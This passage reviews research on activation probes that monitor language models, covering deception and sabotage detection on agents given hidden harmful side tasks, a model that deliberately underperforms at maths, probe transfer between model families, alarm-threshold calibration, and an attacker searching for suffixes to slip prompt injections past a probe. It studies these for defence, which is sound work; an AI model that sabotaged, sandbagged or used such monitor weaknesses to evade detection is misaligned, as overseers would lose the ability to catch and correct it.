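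In nearly all FIBS examples, a reader can tell from the transcript or common knowledge that the final reply is false. The labels therefore don't depend on which model reads the text, so the researchers could use the same examples for all nine models they tested. Eight of these came from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 families, and one came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 family.

They tested the probes on agents that carry out a task for a user, some of which also have secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They scored the agent's activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and used the difference:

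c = s(No) − s(Yes)

If something about the transcript raises both scores by the same amount, the effect cancels out. A shift caused by a model update might cancel too, but the researchers didn't test the probes on updated models.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena sabotage tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena ones, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The advantage was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

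On the largest model in each of the three families, the probes kept improving up to the full training set. This is good evidence that varied data help probes that are refitted for each model in these families, but it doesn't show that the probes' errors became more alike. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and set its threshold on the test steps themselves so that 1% of harmless steps would exceed it, which gives every detector the same false-positive rate.

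The design of the probe mattered more on Kimi K3 than on the other models. The simplest design averages linear probes from several layers, each reading one token. The EFC and axial designs are more complex and combine information from many tokens and layers. All the designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other on the larger Qwen and Nemotron models. On Kimi K3, the linear design scored 0.89 and both complex ones scored 0.98. Someone who used only linear probes might have concluded that Kimi K3 is much harder to monitor. The results cover only one Kimi model, so they can't show whether the whole family shares this sensitivity to probe design.

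FAR.AI also trained FIBS probes on the seven kinds of secretive model that Cooney and colleagues had built on Qwen3.6-27B, and on one new kind. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the probes Cooney and colleagues had trained on narrower data. Part of the improvement may come from the test, because the two studies used different questions and selected lies differently. Comparing the probabilities that the models gave to admitting and denying their goals worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, so it isn't clear that the probe added anything here. These results cover only one base model.

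The probe still failed on the model that deliberately does badly at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the researchers put an example of its bad maths into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They argue that without a reminder the model may not believe it has the habit, a problem that no choice of training data could fix.

FIBS is still mostly artificial. Only 5.5% of its transcripts contain written reasoning, and most of the text comes from models other than the one being monitored. FAR.AI followed it in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains. FAR.AI tests FIBS probes on these scenarios and trains new probes on them. This helps check whether the probes learned features specific to their training dataset, but it again tests transfer between datasets.

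### When mixing kinds of lie didn't help

Two smaller studies found no benefit from combining kinds of lie in the training data. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions, or a mixture of all three, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. The mixture was never the best training set, and at the shallower of two layers it was the worst on average. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors and found that adding more datasets did not help the models detect new kinds of lie. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

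In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, surface similarity predicted transfer better than the category of lie did. Training a detector on examples of a model falsely denying that it could work with ASCII pictures helped the detector catch deliberately bad chess, because both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

These results don't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's. Moustafa and colleagues used 1,000 examples from one dataset, so a mixture gave the probe fewer examples of each kind, all in a similar style. Hopkins and colleagues used about 5,000 examples per run, with lie labels they didn't fully trust, and trained the language model itself instead of a probe. FIBS has about 30 times as many examples, and its researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Any of these differences could explain the better results,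 and nobody has varied them one at a time.

Moustafa and colleagues also compared probe designs on one model, Mistral Small 3.1. A logistic-regression probe had an average AUROC of 0.47 across the four tests and two layers. A probe that separates truth from whether a sentence is negated scored 0.48, and one that also uses products of pairs of activation numbers scored 0.42. Every other design they trained on the same data scored between 0.41 and 0.47. Probes trained on half of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half, so the activations contained the information needed for the tests. Changing the training data affected the scores far more than changing the probe design.

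Nearly every design gave reversed scores on one of the four tests, in which Mistral falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. Most AUROCs on that test were between 0.12 and 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original benchmark, Liars' Bench, reported 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, so probes on two families share this failure. On Gemma 2 27B, AUROCs on the same test ranged from 0.35 to 0.54, but the researchers trained those probes on a different mix of lies, so the gap could come from the training data as easily as from the model.

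### Training with a handful of real cases

All of these approaches need examples of the behaviour, which may be scarce. After a model update, a developer might have thousands of harmless conversations with the new model but only five confirmed cases of deception.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (posted in October 2026, first presented at a 2025 workshop) compared two ways of training in this situation. One uses equal numbers of real and harmless cases, and the other adds hundreds or thousands of harmless ones. The table shows the average change from adding them for the five best probe designs, in AUROC and in the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Each row comes from a single model.

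| Task and model | With 1–10 real cases | With 50–150 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spam email, Gemma 2 9B | +0.045 / +9.3 points | 0.000 / +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers, Llama 3.3 70B | +0.055 / +3.4 points | +0.007 / +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages after training on email, Gemma 2 9B | +0.012 / −3.1 points | −0.011 / −5.9 points |

The mean-shift method suggests why harmless examples help most when real ones are scarce. If each number in the activation has a variance of σ² within each class, the corresponding weight has a variance of

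σ² · (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of real and harmless examples. With 5 of each, this is 0.4σ². With 5 real and 1,750 harmless examples, it is 0.2σ², so half the noise disappears. With 100 of each, it is only 0.02σ² to begin with, and there is little left to gain.

The last row of the table shows that the extra harmless emails slightly reduced the share of spam text messages caught, perhaps because the probe learned more about what ordinary email looks like. A detector could have a similar problem if its users change.

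Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the true-positive rate by about 10 points, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes began to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style, which would be another incidental cue. Probes trained on synthetic deception datasets could overfit in the same way.

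If these gains hold for deception on other models, refitting a probe after each update becomes more practical. But five examples may represent only one kind of deception, and a probe trained on them would then be specialised for that kind, even if its developer wanted a general one.

### Specialised probes or one broad probe

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each. Moustafa and colleagues also suggest using several expert probes, with a mechanism that chooses between them based on context. They point to the large differences between datasets and to the high scores of probes tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. A specialised probe also makes false alarms easier to interpret. For example, a developer worried about concealed abilities can leave harmless fiction out of scope.

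One argument for a single broad probe is that developers can't list every kind of deception in advance. FAR.AI's probes were trained mostly on short conversations and still detected sabotage by agents on three model families. A broad probe also needs only one threshold per model, while five specialised probes on four models need twenty thresholds, each of which can become inaccurate after an update.

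The false alarms of specialised probes also add up. If five probes each flag a different 1% of harmless inputs, together they flag 5%. To keep the total at 1%, each can flag only about 0.2%. On model A from the running example, that stricter threshold would cut the true-positive rate from 75% to 55%. To stay at 75%, a specialised probe would need an AUROC of 0.994 instead of 0.983.

Running several probes adds fewer false positives if they flag the same harmless inputs. Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of their 16 specialised probes fell into four groups, and that the six probes in one group agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. A developer might need only a few specialised probes, at least on Gemma 2 9B. It is unknown whether the same groups would appear on Llama or Qwen.

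No study has compared the two approaches on the same tests. Natarajan and colleagues had no training set as varied as FIBS, and FAR.AI didn't compare its probes with a set of specialised ones. FAR.AI's probe is broad, but writing the question for it can still require knowing what to look for. On the long BashArena tasks, general questions led to too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task.

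## Carrying a trained probe from one model to another

Refitting a probe takes labelled texts, which a developer may no longer have. Privacy rules may have required the developer to delete them, or an outside company may have trained the probe and kept the data. Some researchers therefore try to transfer the existing probe from the model it was trained on (the source model) to the new one (the target model). This works only if the two models represent the monitored property in similar ways, so these experiments also show how much model families have in common.

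### Why copying the weights fails

A probe's weights are meaningful only for activations from the model it was trained on. Alpman and Altun worked with six models whose activation dimension d ranges from 2,560 to 4,096, so a probe from one often has the wrong number of weights for another. The models also have between 32 and 48 layers, so it isn't obvious which layers correspond. One model's activations may be much larger in magnitude than another's. Because each model's training starts from its own random weights, the 17th number in a Llama activation has no particular connection with the 17th number in a Qwen activation.

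A frozen probe can keep working after a model is updated because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and largely preserves the axes of the activation space. Independently trained models have no common starting point.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same activation dimension d, so a probe can be copied from one to the other without conversion. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that probes copied this way did no better than guessing, with a mean AUROC of 0.48 on trivia questions and 0.50 on unsafe responses. When they first converted both models' activations into shared coordinates, the mean AUROC on the trivia questions rose to 0.94. Most of the information was therefore common to both models, but along different axes.

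Layers in different models don't correspond one to one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes learned maps between seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The best maps rebuilt each target layer from several neighbouring source layers at roughly the same relative depth. Maps that used only one source layer for each target layer gave worse results.

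### Earlier work on stitching

In 2015, before language model probes, Lenc and Vedaldi connected image networks using a method later called model stitching. The method trains a simple map to convert one network's activations into activations that another network's later layers can use. If a simple map is enough, the two networks probably encode similar information.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) applied this to pairs of language models from the same family. They learned an affine map in each direction, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant. During training, they penalised the two maps for failing to undo each other. A probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 160-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. They also took directions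 that change the language of a model's response and transferred them between two Gemma 2 models. This worked well for some languages and badly for others, even though models within a family have similar training data.

### Matching two models with a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes is a more restricted way of connecting two models. It needs anchor texts, which are ordinary unlabelled texts that one runs through both models. For each model, one subtracts the average anchor activation, which leaves an activation aᵢ on the source model and bᵢ on the target model for each anchor i. The method then finds the matrix R that minimises

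Σ ‖bᵢ − R·aᵢ‖², with RᵀR = I

The condition on the right means that R can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them. The solution takes three steps:

1. Compute M = Σ bᵢ·aᵢᵀ, a table of how each number on the target model varies with each number on the source model.
2. Split M into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation: M = U·S·Vᵀ. This is the singular value decomposition.
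3. Leave out the stretches: R = U·Vᵀ.

The transferred probe has the weights R·w, where w is the source probe.

Suppose that activations contain only two numbers and that there are four anchors. The source probe is w = (2, 1).

| Anchor | Source activation | Target activation | Source score | Target score, copied probe | Target score, rotated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
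| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Here M has the rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), so it stretches by factors of 8 and 2, then makes a quarter turn. Removing the stretches leaves only the quarter turn, which changes the probe from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The new probe gives every anchor the same score on the target model as the original probe gives it on the source model.

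Real models are never exact rotations of each other, so R gives only the best approximate match. When the two models have different widths, R is not square, but it still preserves distances and angles among the directions it covers. With 600 anchors, R can match at most 599 directions. The rotated probe is still a single list of weights, so it takes no more compute to run than any other linear probe.

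### Describing an activation by its angles to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map altogether. Moschella and colleagues introduced them in 2023. Each activation h becomes a list of its similarities to the anchors. Bakker and Louizos use the angle to each anchor:

rᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖·‖aᵢ‖) )

In the example above, an activation of (1, 1) on the source model corresponds to (−1, 1) on the target model. On both models, its angles to the four anchors are 45°, 45°, 135° and 135°, so a probe trained on these angles would give the same score on either model. Making every activation ten times larger wouldn't change the angles, but stretching the activations along one axis would.

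Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one list before computing the angles, so that they don't have to match layers between models. Their probes have one weight per anchor, 300 or 600 in total, whatever the model's size.

### How well rotated probes rank

Alpman and Altun tested rotation on two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as the source for every other, giving 30 ordered pairs. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions.

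They report how much of the AUROC above chance a transferred probe keeps:

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (refitted AUROC − 0.5)

The table covers mean-shift probes on the 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models.

| Task | Refitted AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe prompts among harmless ones that sound dangerous | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
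| Hard maths problems among easy ones | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True answers among false ones | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

The first three tasks concern properties of the input, and the last, from the TruthfulQA dataset, concerns truthfulness. The other 18 pairs, which involve Llama or OLMo, gave almost the same shares (99%, 97%, 94% and 87%). The result is therefore not limited to Qwen and Gemma, although all six models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

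A transferred probe that keeps 86% of the AUROC above chance can still miss many more cases. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.873 catches 24% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with 0.824 catches 16%. The share kept also depends on the baseline. Refitted logistic probes are better than refitted mean-shift probes at truthfulness, and the transferred mean-shift probe keeps only 74% of their AUROC above chance. Even a transferred probe that ranks cases well can raise many false alarms if it keeps its old threshold.

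A transferred probe can work well even when it points in a very different direction from a refitted one. On the maths task, the cosine between the two was only about 0.13, an angle of more than 80°, yet the transferred probe kept about 95% of the AUROC above chance. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the agreement is well above chance, but most of each probe's direction is orthogonal to the other.

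### Why maps that fit the anchors better transfer worse

Maps more flexible than a rotation predict the other model's activations more accurately. Alpman and Altun tested whether such maps also carry probes across better, trying five alternatives to rotation on all 30 pairs. In the table, fit is the cosine between predicted and real activations on anchor texts held out from fitting, and AUROC is the average for mean-shift probes over the four tasks.

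| Map | Fit, 600 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | Fit, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 |
| Rotation after equalising variances | 0.68 | 0.851 | not reported | not reported |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.849 |
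| Kernel ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

Every alternative fits better than the rotation but transfers worse. This pattern remains with 33 times as many anchors, so a shortage of anchors can't explain it.

Ridge regression shows what goes wrong. It allows any linear map but penalises large weights. If the anchors have variance σ² along some direction, the penalty λ shrinks that direction by a factor of about

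σ² / (σ² + λ)

Directions with little variance shrink the most, because getting them wrong hardly affects the fit. Alpman and Altun found that ridge regression kept 88% of the size of directions in the highest-variance quarter, but only 12% in the lowest-variance quarter. A probe with a weight of 1 on one direction from each quarter would end up with weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

Probes also use directions in which the activations vary little. The quarter of directions with the most variance holds 97% of the variance in the anchor texts, but about 40% of the refitted maths probe and 20% of the truthfulness probe lie outside it. A rotation keeps the probe's weights on all directions in proportion. With 20,000 anchors, the probes transferred by rotation had an average cosine of 0.43 with the refitted ones, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the alternatives. AUROC fell much less than these cosines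 suggest, again because probes pointing in different directions can rank texts similarly.

Two other studies seem to favour flexible maps, but a map that fits better does not always transfer probes better. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) rotated the activations of five small base models towards a common average, then checked whether a text's activation from one model landed closest to the same text's activation from another. At the final layer, rotation succeeded 91% to 93% of the time and free linear maps 82% to 85%. In the middle layers, rotation succeeded only 26% to 40% of the time and the linear maps 56% to 67%. This test measures how well the maps fit, and Alpman and Altun's flexible maps also fit better at 60% depth, but their probes transferred worse.

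Sudakov and colleagues tested probes for wrong answers to trivia questions. Their learned layer maps matched texts correctly 81–85% of the time, compared with 69–76% for maps that pair layers by relative depth. Probe AUROC rose only from about 0.65–0.66 to 0.66–0.69. The maps that matched texts better also transferred probes better, but none of the maps they compared was a plain rotation, so it's unclear whether a rotation would have done better still.

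### Choosing the anchor texts

The kind of anchor text can matter more than the amount. Gabriel and colleagues fitted their shared space to ordinary prose, then tested it on other kinds of text. They matched commands and lists between models 90% of the time but mathematical expressions only 30% of the time, where chance was 10%.

Alpman and Altun saw a similar effect with prompt injection probes that were trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another. With 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors, the transferred mean-shift probe had an AUROC of 0.78. Using a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text instead raised the AUROC to 0.89, slightly above the result with 20,000 SQuAD sentences. However, the mixture made almost no difference on the four main tasks.

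Using unlabelled texts from the monitored task as anchors helped more broadly. It raised the average score over the four tasks from 0.878 to 0.902, mostly by raising the truthfulness score from 0.81 to 0.86. Some of that gain may come from the question template, which was the same in the anchors and the test.

### Why logistic probes travel badly

Alpman and Altun also transferred logistic-regression probes, choosing the regularisation strength by cross-validation on the source model. These probes matched mean-shift probes on harmful requests but did worse on the other tasks. On the maths task, for instance, their AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.78 for mean-shift probes.

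Logistic regression favours directions along which activations vary little within each class, because even a small difference between the classes stands out there. The direction where the unrelated feature cancelled out in the earlier toy case is an example. Roughly, the mean-shift method weights each direction by the gap between the class averages, while logistic regression divides that gap by the within-class variance.

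Suppose a source model has one wide direction, where the classes differ by 1 and the spread is 1, and one narrow direction, where they differ by 0.1 and the spread is 0.1. The two directions separate the classes equally well. The mean-shift weights are 1 and 0.1, and the logistic weights are 1 and 10. On the target model, the wide direction works as before, but the narrow one has no counterpart, so the probe applies the narrow direction's weight to a direction with a spread of 1 that is unrelated to the property.

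| Probe | AUROC on the source model | AUROC on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-shift | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Logistic | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The logistic probe is better at home and almost useless elsewhere, because its large weight now multiplies noise.

To see whether real probes behave this way, Alpman and Altun blended the two methods:

w = [(1 − γ)·Σ + γ·v·I]⁻¹ · (μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes and v is the average variance. At γ = 0, the formula corrects fully for variance, much as logistic regression does. At γ = 1, it gives the mean-shift direction. These are the results on truthfulness:

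| γ | Refitted AUROC | Transferred AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.824 |

A probe works best with a setting of around 0.9 on the model it was trained on, and with a setting of 1 on another model. Someone who tunes a probe on the source model will therefore tend to choose a setting that transfers less well.

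Further measurements support the idea that models share high-variance directions more than low-variance ones. For each direction of variation in the source model, Alpman and Altun measured how closely activations along it tracked those along its rotated counterpart in the target model. Activations tracked each other more closely along directions with more variance in all 120 combinations of model pair and task.

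Low-variance directions are a problem even within one model, because a probe can't estimate them reliably. With γ = 0.3, probes trained on separate halves of the same training set, on the same model, had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for mean-shift probes.

More training data did not help logistic probes catch up on any of the four tasks, although Alpman and Altun had predicted that it would. This suggests that estimation noise is not the whole explanation. With γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 truthfulness examples raised the refitted AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. With the extra data, the probe seems to have learned more about features that only the source model has.

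The explanation doesn't cover every task equally well. The probes for unsafe prompts were trained on a different dataset, and that change caused part of the logistic probes' weakness on this task. It would have hurt them even on a single model. Mean-shift is a sensible default for transfer, but logistic probes beat mean-shift probes at prompt injection, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.78.

### Averaging probes from several families

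If each source model adds its own errors to a transferred probe, averaging probes from several models should cancel some of those errors. Alpman and Altun rotated mean-shift probes from every family except the target's, scaled them to the same length and averaged them.

| Task | Typical single source | Average of sources | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| True answers | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
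| Hard maths problems | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.780 |

For a typical target, averaging closed 38% to 46% of the gap to a refitted probe, excluding targets where a single source already did as well as the refitted probe. Averaging needs no labels from the target model. Most of the benefit came from adding a second family, which improved results by 0.003 to 0.011, and a third added less than 0.004.

These improvements are small, but averaging reduces the risk of picking a bad source. On two of the tasks, the average did as well as the best single source, and identifying that source requires labels from the target model.

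### Relative representations on trivia, safety and maths

Bakker and Louizos tested their method on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and used a separate group of four models for maths. To choose a source for each target, they tested every candidate probe on the other source models and took the one with the highest average AUROC. The anchors came from the task's training texts.

| Task | Ordinary probe, refitted | Anchor-based probe, refitted | Anchor-based probe, transferred |
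|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU trivia | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solution, after 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The transferred probes kept, on average within each group of tasks, 91% of the AUROC above chance for correct trivia answers, 85% for unsafe responses and 88% for maths. Probes that predicted which option the model itself would choose kept 99%. The losses were larger when the false-positive rate had to stay low. On BeaverTails, transfer reduced the share of unsafe responses caught at a 10% false-positive rate from 82% to 64%.

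Some transfers failed completely even though the target model's activations contained the information. On TruthfulQA, probes from the other five models had a mean AUROC of 0.46 on Llama-3.2-3B, while a probe refitted on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of the two-option questions correctly. Across the six models, transferred probes worked better on models that answered more TruthfulQA questions correctly. Similarly, a probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but a probe transferred the other way scored 0.51.

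Weak performance can't explain every failed transfer. Trivia probes transferred well to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.94 for correct answers. But on maths, transferred probes scored 0.52, while refitted ones scored about 0.78. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, but it's unclear whether that is the reason.

Probes for unsafe responses transferred only slightly better between models of the same family (mean AUROC 0.85) than between models of different families (0.81). Matching models by size made no difference. For some pairs, the direction of transfer mattered far more. On BeaverTails, a Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 0.83 on Mistral-7B, but a Mistral probe scored 0.43 on Llama. Mistral was the worst source of the six models, yet among the better targets. Its responses were unsafe more often than the other models', so its probe may have learned from different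 kinds of response, though Bakker and Louizos haven't shown this to be the cause.

Another experiment did find a clear family effect. The researchers hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between two models using only the angles among them. They matched 21% of 600 anchors correctly overall, compared with less than 0.2% expected by chance. On Toxic-chat, the figure was 47% for models of the same family and 5% for models of different families. This suggests that models from different families arrange texts in somewhat similar ways, but much less similarly than models from the same family. Ordinary transfer doesn't require this matching, because the researchers already know which text each anchor represents.

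### The comparison of the two methods

Alpman and Altun ran Bakker and Louizos's anchor-based method on their own 30 pairs. With logistic probes, it had a median AUROC of 0.712 over the four main tasks, compared with 0.820 for rotation. Rotated mean-shift probes reached 0.878. The anchor-based probes did well when refitted on a single model, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the method's lower score.

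Part of the gap comes from joining the raw activations of all layers, which lets layers with large activations dominate the angles. Scaling each layer's activations to the same length before joining them raised the median to 0.735.

The comparison may still understate how well relative representations work. It used SQuAD sentences as anchors for every task, while Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the monitored task. It also took the median over all source models instead of selecting a good one. Anchors from the task improved rotation too, but they might matter more for relative representations, which describe each text only by its relation to the anchors. Rotation was better with generic anchors, but the results don't show which method is better when suitable unlabelled texts are available.

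### When the two models' labels disagree

Transferring a probe is harder when the label depends on what the target model does, as in Alpman and Altun's sycophancy data, where the label requires the model to change its answer to suit the user. On that data, refitted mean-shift probes had a mean AUROC of 0.78, and transferred ones had 0.71. The drop was larger for logistic probes, from 0.82 to 0.62.

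Cohen's kappa measures how far two models' labels agree beyond chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model changes its answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' own answers, a typical pair's labels agreed 70% of the time. Chance would give about 59%, so kappa is only 0.26.

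To separate label disagreement from a failure of the probe, the researchers scored the source probe in stages.

| Probe and activations | Whose labels | AUROC, shared prompts | AUROC, all 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source probe on the source model | Source model's | 0.913 | 0.781 |
| Source probe on the source model | Target model's | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| Transferred probe on the target model | Target model's | 0.798 | 0.707 |

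On the shared prompts, switching from the source model's labels to the target model's causes almost all of the drop in performance, even before the probe is transferred. Rotating the probe adds very little further loss. A better map couldn't prevent the drop from the label switch, because the source probe predicts the source model's behaviour rather than the target's.

On all 300 prompts, however, moving the probe accounts for about 69% of the loss and label disagreement for 31%, although both shares are very uncertain. For logistic probes, moving the probe accounts for about half of the loss even on the shared prompts. Label disagreement is therefore an important cause of failure but not the only one. The evidence covers only four models.

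The same difficulty applies to the trivia probes that Sudakov and colleagues transferred, since each model gets different questions wrong. This may be one reason the probes' AUROC stayed below 0.70.

### Long documents and deliberate evasion

Transferred probes trained on short prompts also did badly on documents of about 4,000 tokens containing hidden malicious instructions, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76. Refitted probes trained on the same prompts scored only 0.77, so nearly all of the problem comes from the change from short to long texts. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.84. Alpman and Altun haven't established why the probes fail.

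They also let an attacker make 20 attempts to find a suffix that would hide a prompt injection. The transferred probe's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and it caught half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaging over four layers raised the share caught to 64%, still well below the 83% for a refitted probe.

### When refitting is better

Alpman and Altun advise developers to refit the probe if the original labelled texts are still available. Running the texts through the new model takes little compute, and the refitted probe is usually better than a transferred one. They recommend transfer mainly for the first days after an upgrade, or when the texts are unavailable.

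Even a few new labels can match a transferred probe. The researchers refitted probes on small numbers of labelled examples and estimated how many it took to equal a single-source transfer:

| Task | Labels needed to match a transferred probe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 4 or fewer |
| Harmful requests | 19 |
| True answers | 21 |
| Hard maths problems | 57 |

Averaging several sources raised the number to 27 for true answers and to more than 64 for harmful requests and maths problems. A developer who can label a hundred texts would therefore gain little from transfer on most of these tasks.

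Alpman and Altun combined the two approaches by starting with the transferred probe and adjusting it with up to 16 labelled examples. Truthfulness was the only one of the four tasks on which the adjusted probe clearly beat both the transferred probe and a probe trained on the examples alone.

To refit a probe for a behaviour such as sycophancy, the developer would have to run the prompts through the new model and label its responses, because the labels on the old texts describe the old model's behaviour.

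## Setting and checking the alarm threshold on each model

A refitted or transferred probe can rank cases well on a new model and still raise far too many false alarms, because its scores have no fixed scale across models. The most direct remedy is to run the same kind of harmless prompts through every model and set each model's threshold so that the same small share of its scores on those prompts falls above it.

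### The quantile rule

For n harmless prompts and a target false-positive rate of α, calculate

r = α·(n + 1), rounded down

The threshold is the r-th highest of the n scores, and the detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, r is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The rule works because a new harmless prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places among the 1,000 stored scores. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top ten, with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, uses the same argument and notes that the false-alarm rate falls short of the target by less than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of stored scores.

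This argument holds whatever the size of the scores or the shape of their distribution. For the invented models in the running example, a 1% target puts the threshold at about 2.33 on model A, 3.49 on model C and 3.02 on model D, and all three then have the same false-positive rate. Methods that correct a detector's probabilities don't guarantee a particular false-positive rate at a threshold. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models used as classifiers, points this out for isotonic regression and temperature scaling (dividing the scores by a constant).

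Tied scores can keep the false alarm rate below the permitted limit. Suppose a monitor gives whole-number scores, and 4% of harmless prompts score 9 or more while 12% score 8 or more. The lowest threshold that meets a 5% limit is then 9, which leaves a fifth of the permitted false alarms unused.

For agents, the developer should usually sort the scores of whole tasks. If a detector checks every step and a single alarm interrupts the task, the developer should take the highest score from each harmless task and apply the rule to those scores. The robot paper does this with successful episodes.

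### Where the guarantee stops

The rule assumes exchangeability, meaning that the stored prompts and the new one could be shuffled into any order without changing their joint probability. Drawing them all at random from the same traffic satisfies this assumption, but choosing tidy examples for the stored set or keeping scores from an earlier version of the model does not.

In Alpman and Altun's transfer study, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the prompts used to set the threshold. They set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous. The transferred mean-shift probes flagged 31% of the XSTest prompts. Probes refitted on the monitored model flagged 27%, so most of the false alarms came from the threshold rather than the transfer. When the threshold was set on half of XSTest's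 safe prompts instead, the transferred probes typically flagged 5.0% of the other half.

Setting thresholds on unsuitable prompts can also create an apparent difference between model families. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured false alarms on messages from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples, flagged 12% of the harmless messages on Llama-3, 24% on Llama-2, 25% on Vicuna and 27% on Mistral. These rates could make Mistral seem more than twice as prone to false alarms as Llama-3, although all four thresholds had the same target. A linear probe also exceeded the target, flagging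 20% of the harmless messages on Llama-2.

A threshold can miss its target false alarm rate even when the calibration and test cases come from the same benchmark. Gao set a threshold for at most 10% false alarms using 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that read planted instructions. The probe then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new cases (18.7%) with different user tasks. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%, so the tasks probably differed in some way that affected the probe.

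### From an average guarantee to a certified threshold

The quantile rule controls the false-positive rate on average across sets of stored prompts. If each set has 1,000 independent prompts and the target is 1%, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets.

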